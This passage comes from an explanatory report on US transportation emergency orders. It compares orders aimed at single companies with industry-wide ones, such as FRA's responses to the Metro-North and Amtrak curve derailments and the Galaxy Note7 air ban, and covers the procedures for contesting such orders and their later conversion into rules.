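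## How does an order to a whole industry differ from an order to one company?

Like PHMSA, FRA has ordered one company to act and merely advised the others. It did so after a Metro-North commuter train took a curve in New York far too fast in December 2013. Seventeen months later an Amtrak train did the same in Philadelphia, and FRA again issued an order to a single railroad. The accidents are similar enough to give some idea of what an industry-wide order in 2013 might have prevented.

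### Two trains that took a curve too fast

Both railroads used automatic train control, which slows or stops a train if the engineer ignores a signal. The system slows a train for a curve only if the railroad has programmed the signals to enforce the curve's speed limit. Neither railroad had done that for the curve where its train derailed, in the direction the train was traveling.

FRA issued Emergency Order 29 to Metro-North five days after its accident. Metro-North had to list every place on its main tracks where the speed limit for passenger trains dropped by more than 20 mph, and write a plan for its signals to enforce the lower limit there. Until it finished the work, trains passing those places needed a second qualified employee, trained to use the emergency brake, in or beside the engineer's cab. By December 9, Metro-North had installed automatic protection at the curve where the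 train derailed, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA issues Emergency Order to Metro-North following crash* (2013).

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Operational Tests and Inspections for Compliance With Maximum Authorized Train Speeds* (2013) advised other railroads to discuss the accident with their crews, teach and remind them about speed limits, and check train speeds more often. It did not recommend changing signals or adding a second person to the cab. The agency explained that the industry's recent record on speeding was good.

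After the Philadelphia accident, FRA issued the Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Order Under 49 U.S.C. 20104* (2015), known as Emergency Order 31, to Amtrak.

| | Metro-North | Amtrak |
|---|---|---|
| Derailment | December 1, 2013, Spuyten Duyvil, the Bronx | May 12, 2015, Frankford Junction, Philadelphia |
| Speed entering the curve | About 82 mph | About 106 mph |
| Limit before the curve | 70 mph | 80 mph |
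| Limit in the curve | 30 mph | 50 mph |
| Deaths | 4 | 8 |
| Time from accident to order | 5 days | 9 days |
| Places covered | Drops of more than 20 mph anywhere on its main tracks | Curves with drops of more than 20 mph on the Northeast Corridor |
| Second employee at those places | Required until the signals enforced the limit | Offered as an example where signal changes were not feasible |
| Advice to other railroads | Training and speed checks | Signal changes, or a second crew member |

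Emergency Order 31 affected both Amtrak and the other railroads that run passenger trains through the same curves. Where those railroads' trains had the same speed limits as Amtrak's, Amtrak's new signals had to slow them too. If Amtrak adopted a substitute procedure instead, the other railroads had to follow it.

On the day it issued that order, the Federal Railroad Administration (2015) promised further steps on all passenger corridors. It followed up on June 9 with *Safety Advisory 2015-03* (Federal Railroad Administration, 2015), which recommended that every passenger railroad survey its track and change its signals much as Amtrak had to. By then two trains had derailed in the same way on different railroads, but railroads other than Amtrak could still decline.

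### What an industry-wide order in 2013 might have changed

The limit at Frankford Junction dropped by 30 mph, from 80 to 50. If FRA had applied Metro-North's 20 mph test to every passenger railroad in 2013, Amtrak would have had to list the curve, put a second person in the cab there almost at once, and plan a signal change. It would have had 17 months to do this before the accident. Amtrak completed the work at that curve quickly, after the derailment and before it resumed service.

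Amtrak had considered the curve before and decided not to protect it for northbound trains. Philadelphia Magazine's *NTSB* explains why, drawing on the accident investigators' report on the signals. A train would tip over in the curve at 98 mph. Southbound trains approached at up to 110 mph, so after an earlier crash in Boston, Amtrak programmed the signals to slow them. Northbound trains had a limit of 80 mph, so Amtrak assumed none would reach 98. But that limit existed only in the timetable, and the locomotive could go up to 125 mph. Amtrak reopened the decision only after its own accident.

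The effect of a hypothetical 2013 order would therefore have depended on its wording. A fixed test, such as a drop of more than 20 mph, would have overridden Amtrak's reasoning. If FRA had instead let each railroad write its own plan, as it did for parked trains in Emergency Order 28, Amtrak could have written the same reasoning into its plan.

It is also impossible to know whether Amtrak would have made temporary signal changes under such an order. It was installing positive train control, a more advanced system that enforces speed limits everywhere, and had to finish by the end of 2015. It might have asked to skip signal changes that would delay that work, as Emergency Order 31 later allowed. FRA suggested that in such cases the engineer and a second employee could talk by radio before each curve, but the engineer in Philadelphia was probably distracted by the radio. The NTSB concluded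 that he lost track of where he was after listening to a six-minute conversation about another train, whose windshield someone had apparently broken with a rock.

A second person in the cab might have been listening to the same conversation, but would have needed to act only slightly earlier than the engineer did. Emergency braking slowed the train from 106 mph to 102 in three seconds. At that rate, about six seconds of braking before the curve would have brought it below 98 mph. This estimate is rough because brakes take time to build up force, but it suggests that a second person had a reasonable chance of preventing the derailment.

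It is also unclear whether FRA could have justified an industry-wide order in 2013. FRA based its order against Metro-North partly on three other accidents on that railroad's tracks the same year. As FRA described them, none involved speeding. One train derailed where inspectors had found a defective rail joint, a trainee controller apparently let a train into a work zone, and a freight train derailed for reasons then still under investigation. These accidents were a reason to distrust Metro-North's management, but FRA could not use them to justify an order against other railroads.

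The other half of FRA's finding was that Metro-North lacked automatic protection at its curves, as did any railroad that had not programmed its signals to provide it. FRA knew that some railroads had programmed theirs, but it did not say how many had not. It could have found out by ordering only the survey, which it gave Metro-North four days and Amtrak five days to complete.

### An order about one product

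In October 2016 the department issued an emergency order that doesn't fit neatly into either category. It banned the Samsung Galaxy Note7, whose battery could overheat and catch fire, from all air transport in, to or from the United States. The danger came from one company's product, but the order applied to everyone who might carry the phone, including passengers, airlines and cargo shippers.

On September 8 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, advised passengers not to charge the Note7 on board or put it in checked baggage. Samsung and the Consumer Product Safety Commission recalled the phones a week later, but some of the replacements overheated too. Samsung stopped production on October 11 without finding the cause, and the recall expanded to every Note7 on October 13. The department issued its ban the next day, effective at noon on October 15.

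The order on Samsung's recalled phones required airlines to warn passengers just before boarding and turn away anyone who would not give up the phone. Airlines could not reliably find one in a passenger's pocket, which is presumably why the order also required passengers who had brought one by mistake to switch it off and keep it on them. The stated maximum penalty was $179,933 per violation per day, with no lower maximum for individual travelers. In January 2017 the department amended the order to drop the boarding warning, because Samsung had recovered more than 93 percent of the phones and wireless companies were sending out software to disable the rest.

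Four weeks before the Note7 order, FAA (2016) had used the same legal power against one battery maker, Braille Battery of Florida. A FedEx delivery truck carrying four of its packages caught fire on June 3, 2016. Braille could not show that the batteries had passed the required safety test, and the laboratory named on its test report denied testing them. FAA warned the company on June 15, but it sent about 103 more batteries by air over the next two months. At least three were of a type with no proof of testing, and packers had left out required liner bags and ties. FAA's order required Braille to publish its complete test records and show that its staff could pack a battery properly before shipping by air again.

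Both orders state, in nearly the same words, that "just one fire incident poses a high risk of death", but they relied on different evidence. FAA spent over three months building a case about how Braille behaved. The department needed no evidence about any airline or passenger, because a Note7 was equally dangerous whoever carried it. An industry-wide order is easiest to justify when the hazard is in the thing itself, such as a phone or a defective batch of pipe, because it then matters little how careful each company is.

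### The two kinds of order compared

| | Order to one company | Order to a whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Facts about one company, often available within days | Reason to think that many companies share the hazard |
| Who pays | The company and its customers, or taxpayers if it is public | Every company covered, including those without the hazard |
| Fairness to careful companies | They pay nothing | They pay too, unless they already meet the terms |
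| Effect on competition | The company bears a cost that its rivals escape | The terms are equal, but paperwork weighs more on small companies |
| Speed of drafting | 5 days for Metro-North, 9 for Amtrak, over 3 months for Braille | 27 days for Emergency Order 28; 1 day after the full recall for the Note7 |
| Checking compliance | The agency can approve one plan and follow it up | Easy for a simple ban, hard if each company writes its own plan |
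| Main risk of error | The same hazard remains at other companies | A drafting mistake affects everyone at once |

An industry-wide order needs different evidence from an order to one company, because its value depends on what share of companies have the hazard. Suppose, using invented figures, that a repair costs $1 million per company and avoids $4 million of expected harm at a company that has the hazard. Ordering the repair at a company known to have the hazard is clearly worthwhile. Ordering it everywhere is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the companies have the hazard. In general, the share of companies with the hazard must be larger than the cost of the repair divided by the harm it avoids.

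The threshold falls sharply if the agency first orders every company to check for the hazard, so the agency needs much less evidence to justify that step. If a check costs $20,000 and only companies that find the hazard have to make the repair, the order's benefits exceed its costs when more than about 0.7 percent of companies have the hazard ($20,000 divided by the $3 million net gain from each repair). Such an order depends on companies reporting honestly, and an emergency may not leave time for two steps.

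An industry-wide order also burdens careful companies less if it sets a result and exempts them once they achieve it. Under the Metro-North terms, a railroad whose signals already enforced its speed limits on curves would have had no reason to add a second person to the cab. An order that prescribes a procedure, such as a daily briefing, burdens a careful company as much as a careless one.

The effects on competition are harder to predict. Metro-North has no rival railroad on its lines, so the order it received probably sent few passengers to competitors. A manufacturer in a crowded market could lose customers while it complied, which is harsh if its rivals have the same hazard and have just been lucky. However, if every accident led to an industry-wide order, a company would lose less by being careless, because its competitors would share the burden.

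### Which orders require an individual hearing?

The Supreme Court distinguished individual decisions from general policy in two cases about Denver taxes. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving their street and divided the cost according to how much it thought each lot had benefited. The owners could object only in writing. The Court held that they were entitled to a hearing where they could argue and offer evidence.

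In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent. A property owner sued because it had not been given a hearing, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving each a direct voice is impracticable, and their protection is their political power over those who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* because it involved a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

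*Londoner* covers the Metro-North and Braille orders, because they depended on what one company had done. In an emergency, the Constitution still lets the hearing come after the order. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago*, also from 1908, the Court allowed the city to seize and destroy rotten poultry before any hearing, since the owner could sue afterward. *Bi-Metallic* covers the 2014 crude-oil testing order, because that order was based on how shippers in general graded their oil. The Constitution therefore probably did not require individual hearings at all.

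Congress has nevertheless given companies under industry-wide orders a trial-type hearing afterward. In pipeline law, that hearing is fuller than the one a company gets over an order about its own pipe, and Chaparral Energy asked PHMSA to correct the imbalance. *Londoner* would suggest giving the fuller hearing to the company that was singled out. The best explanation is that the fuller hearing makes up for the agency issuing the industry-wide order without taking public comments.

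The distinction is less clear when an industry is small. An order to "every company that does X" may cover only three companies, and whether it makes sense will depend on the facts about each. Courts would then have good reason to look past the order's wording and ask whether the agency was judging particular companies.

### Is an industry-wide order really a rule?

The Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that sets law or policy. Emergency Order 30, which told railroads how fast to run oil trains in big cities until further notice, fits that definition well. The Federal Register lists Emergency Orders 29 and 31 under "Notices" and the Note7 order, which bound more people, under "Rules and Regulations". Placement in the Federal Register does not settle an order's legal status.

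If such an order is a rule in substance, the act's "good cause" exception lets an agency issue it quickly, without public comment, when the agency finds that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and explains why. Courts read the exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court struck down a temporary rule that let Navistar, a struggling engine maker, keep selling engines that missed a pollution standard if it paid a penalty. Navistar's competitors had sued, and the court did not accept that one company's difficulties were an emergency. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the same court had accepted good cause for rules that let FAA quickly ground pilots whom security officials considered a threat.

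The emergency powers in transport law are separate from the good cause exception and mostly more favorable to companies. An agency that shows good cause can issue a rule with no end date and no hearing afterward, and the rule can do more than abate a hazard. An emergency order can go no further than the danger requires, and a company can demand a hearing on it. A company might therefore prefer an emergency order to a rule issued for good cause, although it would usually rather have a chance to comment first.

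The case against these orders is that they bind people who had no chance to point out mistakes. Holmes's answer in *Bi-Metallic* is weaker here than it was for a tax, because voters have little influence over the staff who write an emergency order in a few days. The department, for example, corrected a mistake in its testing order only after refiners complained. Towns beside the tracks had no comparable way to object that an order was too weak, and a hearing held at a company's request would not have given them one.

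The one-year review in PHMSA's pipeline regulations partly addresses this concern, because it pushes a lasting order into rulemaking. Railroad orders face no such review, and Emergency Order 28 was already functioning as a rule by the time a permanent rule replaced it. Emergency Order 30 was easier to defend because it was due to end when a rule that had already been through public comment took effect.

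Orders to single companies can also become general policy without public comment. FRA used a drop of more than 20 mph as its test for Metro-North, then repeated it in its advice to all railroads, the Amtrak order and the 2015 advisory. It didn't explain in any of them why it chose 20. This is legal, since the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that agencies may develop policy through individual cases. But railroads that disagreed with the number, and passengers who wanted a lower one, never had a formal chance to say so.

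An agency could modestly improve the process by inviting comments on the day it issues an order. PHMSA did this in 2016, when it took comments on its temporary pipeline regulations for 60 days. Inviting comments would not delay the order, and the agency could correct its mistakes without waiting for a company to file a petition.

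## How can a company contest an order that is already in force?

A company has to obey an emergency order while contesting it, even if it eventually wins. It can petition the department to change or withdraw the order, and later go to court, but neither step automatically suspends the order.

### The steps under each law

The Code of Federal Regulations lists FRA's steps for contesting an order in *Review procedures*, and the steps for hazardous materials and pipeline orders in separate parts. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) revised the department's general procedures but did not amend any of these three sets of steps.

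| | Railroads | Hazardous materials | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may petition | Not specified | A company that received the order | An owner or operator that the order binds and harms |
| Deadline to petition | None stated | 20 days after the order | None stated |
| What the petition must contain | Only that it be in writing | Each part the company wants changed, all its evidence, and any disputed facts if it wants a formal hearing | The same |
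| First response | A conference, at the earliest date the company accepts | A written reply from the agency's lawyers, within 5 days if they file one | The same |
| Formal hearing | Starts within 14 days of the company's request, which is due within 15 days after the conference | Judge reports within 25 days of the petition | The same |
| Who decides | FRA's Administrator or an administrative law judge | PHMSA's Chief Safety Officer, on the judge's recommendation if there was a hearing | PHMSA's Associate Administrator for Pipeline Safety, on the same basis |
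| Deadline to decide | 3 months after the petition | 30 days after the petition | 30 days after the petition |
| If the agency has not decided | Order lapses 30 days after its own date | Order lapses 30 days after the petition | Order lapses 30 days after the petition |
| How the agency can prevent the lapse | Written finding that the emergency still exists | Written finding that the hazard still exists | Written finding that the hazard still exists |
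| Court | Court of appeals, after a final decision | Court of appeals, after a final decision | District court, after a final decision or a written finding that extends the order |

The hearing schedule in the railroad regulation can run past the review deadline in the railroad statute. Suppose a railroad petitions on day 10 and meets FRA on day 12. It then has until day 27 to request a hearing, and FRA has until day 41 to start one. But under the statute, the order lapses at about day 30 if FRA hasn't finished the review.

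The regulation appears to be older than the 30-day limit. The 1970 version of the statute, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Louisville and Nashville Railroad Company v. John M. Sullivan* (1980), had no such limit. Congress restated the section in October 1980, according to the U.S. Code, and the current text includes the limit. The regulation still cites the 1970 law. When the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) revised its rules of practice, it updated addresses for a different kind of petition but did not change this procedure. A statute overrides a regulation, so FRA would have to sign a written finding by day 30 to keep a contested order in force. The statute does not specify what happens if a railroad petitions after day 30.

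The lapse protects companies less than it seems to, because the government can prevent it with a written finding that the danger continues, without holding a hearing first. The pipeline regulation gives PHMSA more reason to avoid that finding, because it lets an operator go to court at once. A shipper under a hazardous-materials order has to wait for the final decision before going to court, even if the decision is late.

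The department also reviews its own orders, so a company gets a decision from someone outside the department only when it reaches a court. In hazardous-materials and pipeline cases, an administrative law judge hears the evidence but only recommends an outcome. The Associate Administrator, who makes the final decision in pipeline cases, works for the Administrator who issued the order. For railroads, federal regulations allow FRA's Administrator to preside over the hearing. If a judge presides instead, the losing side can appeal to the Administrator within 20 days.

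The pipeline regulation puts the burden of proof on PHMSA, which must show that its order is more likely than not to be valid. PHMSA has to prove a substantial likelihood of serious harm, but not that an explosion is more likely than not. A likelihood well below 50 percent might be substantial. The other two regulations do not mention the burden of proof, but the Administrative Procedure Act generally places it on whoever proposes an order.

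### A shipper's petition in 2014

A hypothetical company has received the crude-oil testing order of February 25, 2014. It ships oil from a single field and has tested that oil at the well every month for a year. Every test put the oil in packing group I, so the company already uses the tank cars approved for that group. Its lawyers read the order as requiring a new test before each trainload.

The company's petition would identify the testing clause, ask the department to accept the monthly tests, and attach the results. To get a formal hearing, the company would also have to name a material fact in dispute, such as whether the oil varies from month to month. If it only asked what "sufficient frequency" meant, the Chief Safety Officer could decide from the written submissions, because the question concerns the order's wording.

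If the company filed on the last possible day, the case would run as follows.

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 25 | 0 | The order takes effect |
| March 17 | 20 | Last day to petition |
| March 20 | 23 | The case goes to a judge, unless the Chief Safety Officer has ruled that the petition disputes no material fact |
| March 24 | 27 | Last day for the department's lawyers to reply, since March 22 was a Saturday |
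| April 11 | 45 | The judge's report is due |
| April 14 | 48 | Last day to ask for reconsideration, since April 12 was a Saturday |
| April 16 | 50 | The final decision is due, or the order lapses unless the department extends it |

The company would have to keep testing each trainload for all 50 days or risk a penalty of up to $175,000. The judge would have less than four weeks to hear witnesses and write findings, and the company would have one working day to find errors in the judge's report.

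Filing earlier would help only a little. A decision on a petition filed on February 27 would be due on March 31. AFPM, the refiners' association, sent a letter on February 27 instead, and it worked more than three weeks before that deadline. The amended order came out a week after the letter and would have given the invented company what it wanted.

### Why courts accept a hearing after the event

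In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a procedure that let federal officials make multiple seizures of a product once they found probable cause, without hearing from the company. In late 1948, officials had made 11 seizures of Nutrilite, a food supplement, in different places because they believed that a booklet sold with it misled buyers. The Court held that when only property is at stake, a company is entitled to a hearing at some stage, and this company could contest each seizure in court. The Court compared the officials' finding to an indictment, which a grand jury can issue without hearing the accused.

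*Ewing* upheld seizures based on officials' complaint about misleading claims, which is a weaker reason to act than an emergency, so it would support an order to stop shipping dangerous oil more easily than it supported those seizures.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) is closer to the transport orders. A federal law required the Secretary of the Interior to stop a surface mine immediately if an inspection found a violation that endangered the public or threatened serious, imminent environmental harm. Coal producers argued that mine owners should get a hearing first. The Court disagreed, because protecting public health and safety justified acting at once and owners could get a quick review. They could ask for temporary relief and receive an answer within five days, then go to court. The order also expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing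 at or near the mine.

The producers pointed out that officials would sometimes close a mine by mistake. The Court replied that errors occur in any regulatory program, and that the question was whether the procedure as a whole could be fair to owners. That reasoning helps the department, but the mining law required a decision on temporary relief within a few days, and the transport procedures do not.

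The general test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits based on written evidence, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court ruled against him after weighing what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much a fuller procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings.

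Under that test, the 2014 testing order is a closer case than an order to stop a runaway train would be. Shippers stood to lose money, which counts for less than losing a person's only income. But the risk of a mistake was high, and the department could have reduced it by showing a few shippers a draft. The government had a strong interest in preventing fires, but the department had been looking into Bakken oil for months, so a few more days would have mattered less. A court would probably still have upheld the procedure, partly because the order applied to the whole industry and *Bi-Metallic* suggests that the Constitution required no individual hearings.

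None of these cases solves the problem of lost money. Eldridge could receive back payments if he won, but a shipper that wins its petition usually cannot recover what it spent on unnecessary tests, because the federal government is generally immune from damages claims unless Congress has allowed them. This is a good reason to require agencies to answer quickly when a company asks for temporary relief.

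### The railroad that won in court

On February 7, 1979, FRA issued Emergency Order 11 to the Louisville and Nashville Railroad, which had 10,600 miles of track. The order limited every train carrying hazardous materials to 30 mph, set rules on where certain cars could go in a train, and doubled the required number of track inspections. FRA cited 18 derailments, and accidents on the railroad had killed 16 people in 1978. The railroad challenged the order in court, claiming that it cost the company several million dollars and drove away customers.

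The order went in and out of force while judges disagreed. Two judges on a three-judge appeals panel suspended it on February 26. The full appeals court reinstated it on April 4 by a vote of 7 to 2. District Judge Gerhard Gesell struck it down on June 18, and the following January the same panel refused, by 2 to 1, to revive it while FRA appealed. The order was in force for a total of about three months at most.

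FRA argued that the railroad should have used the agency's own review first, so that the Administrator could have the first "bite at the apple". The D.C. Circuit panel answered that he had already had it when he issued the order. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) dates FRA's formal procedures for the review to March 9, 1979, a month after the order.

The railroad won mainly because the 1970 statute covered only a "facility or piece of equipment" in unsafe condition. FRA's lawyer could not point to a paragraph of the order that identified defective track. He also admitted that FRA was worried about training, maintenance and discipline, and might keep the restrictions on a section of track even after the railroad had repaired it. He suggested that the two sides could work out solutions together, which Gesell called "no standard in a courtroom". Gesell also found a due process violation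 under the Fifth Amendment. A later hearing is of little use to a company that cannot tell from the order what it must disprove or repair.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who dissented, thought the majority had limited FRA to small problems. Track defects scattered across the system had caused 11 of the 18 derailments, so he would have kept the speed limit on each section until the railroad showed it was safe. FRA had already begun to lift the limit on sections that passed inspection. The majority replied that FRA's inspections had found 1,288 violations on 854 miles of track in six months, so the agency could have named those places in the order. But those inspections covered only about a seventh of the railroad's main and branch lines, and FRA could not name defects on track it had not inspected. Wilkey had the better argument about safety, but the majority probably read the words of the statute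 correctly.

Congress rewrote those words later in 1980. The current text covers unsafe practices as well as conditions, so poor training could now support an order. It also requires FRA to state how a company can obtain relief, addressing one of Gesell's complaints. It is unclear whether the ruling prompted the change. The same order would have a better chance in court today, though a judge could still object if the order failed to describe the danger.

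The majority did not object to broad orders as such. It contrasted Emergency Order 11 with FRA's first ten orders, which it considered specific. One removed all freight cars with a certain type of steel wheel from service, and another dealt with uninsulated tank cars carrying flammable gas. Both could affect many companies, but each company could look at a car and know whether the order applied.

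### Why a company might not petition

It is not clear how many other companies have petitioned or sued. Pipeline operators have probably never contested an industry-wide order, because PHMSA does not appear to have issued one. There are several reasons to expect few formal challenges from railroads and shippers.

The February 2014 letter shows that an informal request can be faster and cheaper than a formal challenge. The Federal Railroad Administration also offered special approvals under Emergency Order 28 to railroads with an equally safe alternative. The railroad review procedure starts with a conference, where a company can propose changes and may settle the matter without a hearing.

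Timing also discourages petitions. Railroads had to comply with Emergency Order 28 by September 1, 2013. If a railroad had petitioned the day FRA issued the order, the regulation would have given FRA until early November to decide. By then the railroad would have written its plan and trained its crews, so winning would have helped it little. Emergency Order 30 gave railroads only seven days to comply.

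A company may also prefer not to argue against a safety order weeks after people have died, particularly if its rivals are complying quietly. The company that files a petition pays for it, even though a successful challenge to the whole order would also help its competitors. A trade association could spread the cost, but it does not operate pipelines or ship oil, so a member would probably have to file under those two regulations. The Louisville and Nashville had a stronger incentive to sue because it bore the entire cost of its order.

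Few challenges would therefore not prove that companies thought the orders were sound.

### If one company wins, does the order fall for the others?

Whether a successful challenge lifts the order for everyone depends on why the company wins. If the company shows that its own operations are safe, only it needs relief. PHMSA can release a single pipeline operator and leave the order in force for the rest. For railroads, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Presiding officer; powers* allows the hearing officer to modify an order as well as set it aside, which should let the officer exempt one railroad. The hypothetical shipper with its monthly tests would be in this position, because its evidence would not show that a terminal mixing oil from hundreds of trucks is safe.

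If the company instead shows that there is no imminent hazard, or that the order goes beyond the statute, its argument applies to every company the order covers, and the agency would have little reason to keep enforcing the order against the others. A court might still limit its ruling to the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who are not part of a lawsuit, but it left open whether courts can set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

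Many individual wins could also weaken the agency's general finding that a practice is hazardous. If 3 of 200 operators prove that their repairs are sound, the order still makes sense for the other 197, but if 120 prove it, the agency should reconsider the finding. For pipelines, PHMSA can combine petitions that raise the same issues, so that one judge sees the pattern. The hazardous-materials regulation does not provide for combining petitions.

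Under both the hazardous-materials and pipeline regulations, "the emergency order" lapses if the agency does not decide a petition within 30 days, and neither text limits the lapse to the company that petitioned. On a literal reading, one small shipper's undecided petition would end the order for the entire industry. A court might read the lapse more narrowly, but an agency would be unwise to rely on that. It would be safer to extend the order by signing a finding that the hazard continues before the first petition's 30 days run out, so extensions of industry-wide orders are likely to become routine.

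## Did the orders improve safety, and when did the department issue none?

FRA turned three of its industry-wide emergency orders into permanent rules, so it evidently thought most of their requirements were worth keeping. It is harder to tell whether the orders prevented accidents, because the worst accidents are rare and the figures FRA gave to support the rules mostly describe the years before the orders. The department has also responded to several serious hazards with advice or voluntary agreements instead of an emergency order.

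### Emergency Order 24 and hand-operated switches

A railroad switch is a movable piece of track that sends a train onto one line or another. On lines without signals, an engineer gets no warning if the last crew left a hand-operated switch set for a side track. A switch left this way caused the 2005 chlorine accident at Graniteville, South Carolina, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Rules* (2008). A Norfolk Southern crew parked its train on a side track and did not reset the switch, so the next train left the main line at about 47 mph and hit the parked one. The first crew had broken a company rule but no federal one.

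Four days after the accident, FRA published a safety advisory recommending better communication and a form on which crews would record every switch they moved. According to the Federal Register's *Emergency Order Requiring Special Handling, Instruction and Testing of Railroad Operating Rules* (2005), another such accident happened the day after the advisory, then only one minor accident until July 7. Five more followed in ten weeks, and the last of them killed an engineer. FRA concluded that the advisory "has lost its effectiveness" and issued Emergency Order 24 on October 19.

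FRA credited the advisory with the quiet months, and it may have been right. At the 2004 rate of eight accidents a year, about four would have happened between January 12 and July 6, but only one did. The chance of at most one accident at that rate is about 10 percent, so luck could also explain the lull.

FRA considered binding only the 13 railroads, out of 685, that had had such accidents since 2000. It decided against this because small and large railroads used similar switches and practices, many employees were new, and 11 of the 27 accidents in six years had involved a train carrying hazardous materials. But it automatically exempted any railroad whose rules already required trains to approach these switches prepared to stop, or whose switches all had warning indicators. About five weeks later, FRA amended the order to clarify it and widen the exemptions.

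BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, published a criticism of the order as a "stop-gap measure at best". The union argued that the real problems were the lack of signals on these lines, tired crews and staff shortages, and that railroads blamed "worker error" for accidents their own rules had caused. The criticism has some force, since six of the order's seven requirements concerned what employees did, knew or wrote down, and the seventh was to hand out copies of the order. But fitting signals to thousands of switches would have taken years.

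### Emergency Order 26 and phones

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a stop signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. A text message had been sent from the commuter engineer's phone within 30 seconds of the collision. Nineteen days after the collision, FRA issued Emergency Order 26, which restricted train crews' use of phones and other electronic devices.

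The Federal Railroad Administration's *Restrictions on Railroad Operating Employees' Use of Cellular Telephones* (2010) made most of the order permanent, with exceptions that FRA added partly because of a letter challenging some provisions. In 22 months, FRA inspectors found about 249 possible violations of the order, and the safety office recommended enforcement in 56 of them. These figures don't give a violation rate without the number of inspections, but they show that a ban with penalties did not end the prohibited use.

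FRA estimated that the order and the rule together would cost up to $42.9 million over 20 years. It expected them to prevent more than one death every two years, which it thought would probably justify the cost. If a life is valued at $6 million, about the department's figure at the time, preventing one death every two years is worth $3 million a year. Over 20 years at a 3 percent discount rate, that comes to about $45 million, roughly equal to the highest cost estimate.

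Whether phones were killing people that often depends heavily on Chatsworth. The five earlier accidents that FRA described in the rule killed four people in about six years. That is only slightly above the break-even rate, and phones may not have caused all four deaths.

### How long the orders stood in for rules

| | Order 24 (switches) | Order 26 (phones) | Order 28 (parked trains) |
|---|---|---|---|
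| Main accident | Graniteville, January 2005 | Chatsworth, September 2008 | Lac-Mégantic, July 2013 |
| Accident to order | 286 days, with an advisory in between | 19 days | 27 days |
| Order to proposed rule | 12 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| Order to final rule | 28 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Order to rule taking effect | 30 months | 30 months | 26 months |

In all three cases, railroads had to follow an order for more than two years without having had a chance to comment on it. FRA had hoped to finish the switch rule soon after proposing it in 2006. Its advisory committee of railroads, unions and others could not agree on a recommendation, despite eight two-day working group meetings.

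The switch rule dropped the form that the order had required crews to fill in. The NTSB had investigated accidents in which crews filled in similar forms about signals and still missed the signals. FRA instead required crew members to confirm a switch's position with each other before the train left. This favors making the rule later, since FRA could use what it had learned while the order was in force.

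### What the 2015 rule kept and dropped

The committee did agree on parked trains. It held an emergency session on August 29, 2013, and its working group met four times before approving a recommendation on March 4, 2014. The full committee adopted it by the start of April, eight months after the order. FRA then took five months to publish a proposal and another 11 to issue the final rule, so most of the two years passed after railroads and unions had agreed on what they wanted.

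Railroads also got one change much sooner. On August 27, 2013, 25 days after the order, FRA granted a joint request from two railroad associations. Crews moving cars around could then leave equipment unattended without calling the dispatcher, if they applied the air brakes in emergency and set the required hand brakes.

| | Emergency Order 28 | 2015 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, job briefings and checks after emergency responders | Required | Kept |
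| Materials poisonous to inhale | Covered trains with five or more tank cars | Covers trains with one or more |
| Tank cars holding only residue | Counted as loaded, under FRA's guidance | Exempt |
| Locomotive cab | Lock it or remove the reverser | Lock it; removing the reverser is a backup |
| Locks on locomotives | Not required | Required on any locomotive left unattended outside a yard |
| Report on securement | Dispatcher records it | A second qualified person confirms it, with no written record |
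| Review of hand-brake numbers | Required | Dropped, because FRA considered it finished |

The new threshold for poisonous materials covered a train with four chlorine cars, which the order's first two requirements had not. The Association of American Railroads, the large railroads' trade group, had already been applying the order to trains with a single such car. The exemption for residue, however, reduced coverage. New York State's transportation department and Riverkeeper, an environmental group, objected that a nearly empty tank car can still be dangerous. FRA replied that a release from one does much less harm than a release from a full car, and that the cost of covering nearly empty cars was not justified.

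The main dispute was over hand brakes. In October 2014 Canada had replaced its instruction to set a "sufficient" number with specific numbers based on the train's weight and the slope. New York State and an association of freight car owners asked FRA to do something similar. FRA refused because it thought the right number depended on too many things to fit in a table, which might call for too few brakes or too many.

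A table could set a minimum number of hand brakes and still leave crews to test whether they held, which weakens FRA's concern that crews would set too few. A minimum would also have ruled out MMA's nine-brake rule. FRA's approach relies on railroads to write good instructions and on crews to test the brakes properly, and at Nantes the instructions and the test had both failed.

Riverkeeper called the option of leaving trains unattended under a company plan a "loophole". FRA answered that its rules had always let railroads leave equipment unattended if they secured it, and it kept the right to require changes to a bad plan.

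### What FRA's cost estimate counted

The Federal Railroad Administration estimated the rule's benefits at $1,163,669 over 20 years and its costs at $86,685, with future amounts discounted at 7 percent a year. The benefits do not include the value of preventing a derailment. About 84 percent of them came from less recordkeeping, mostly because the order had required records that the rule did not, and the rest came from less vandalism.

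FRA compared the rule with the emergency order already in force. That is a legitimate way to measure what the rule added, but it leaves out what railroads had been spending since 2013 to follow the order. FRA estimated that attending trains would cost the whole industry only $36,685 over 20 years, or about $3,500 a year, which can't be the full cost of keeping people with trains. For the phone rule, FRA had also estimated costs against conditions before the order. If it had done the same in 2015, it would have had to estimate how many runaways the requirements would prevent.

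### Did runaways become less common?

US railroads reported about 264 accidents caused by improperly secured equipment from January 2010 through May 2014, or about five a month. About 98 of them involved equipment with hazardous-materials placards.

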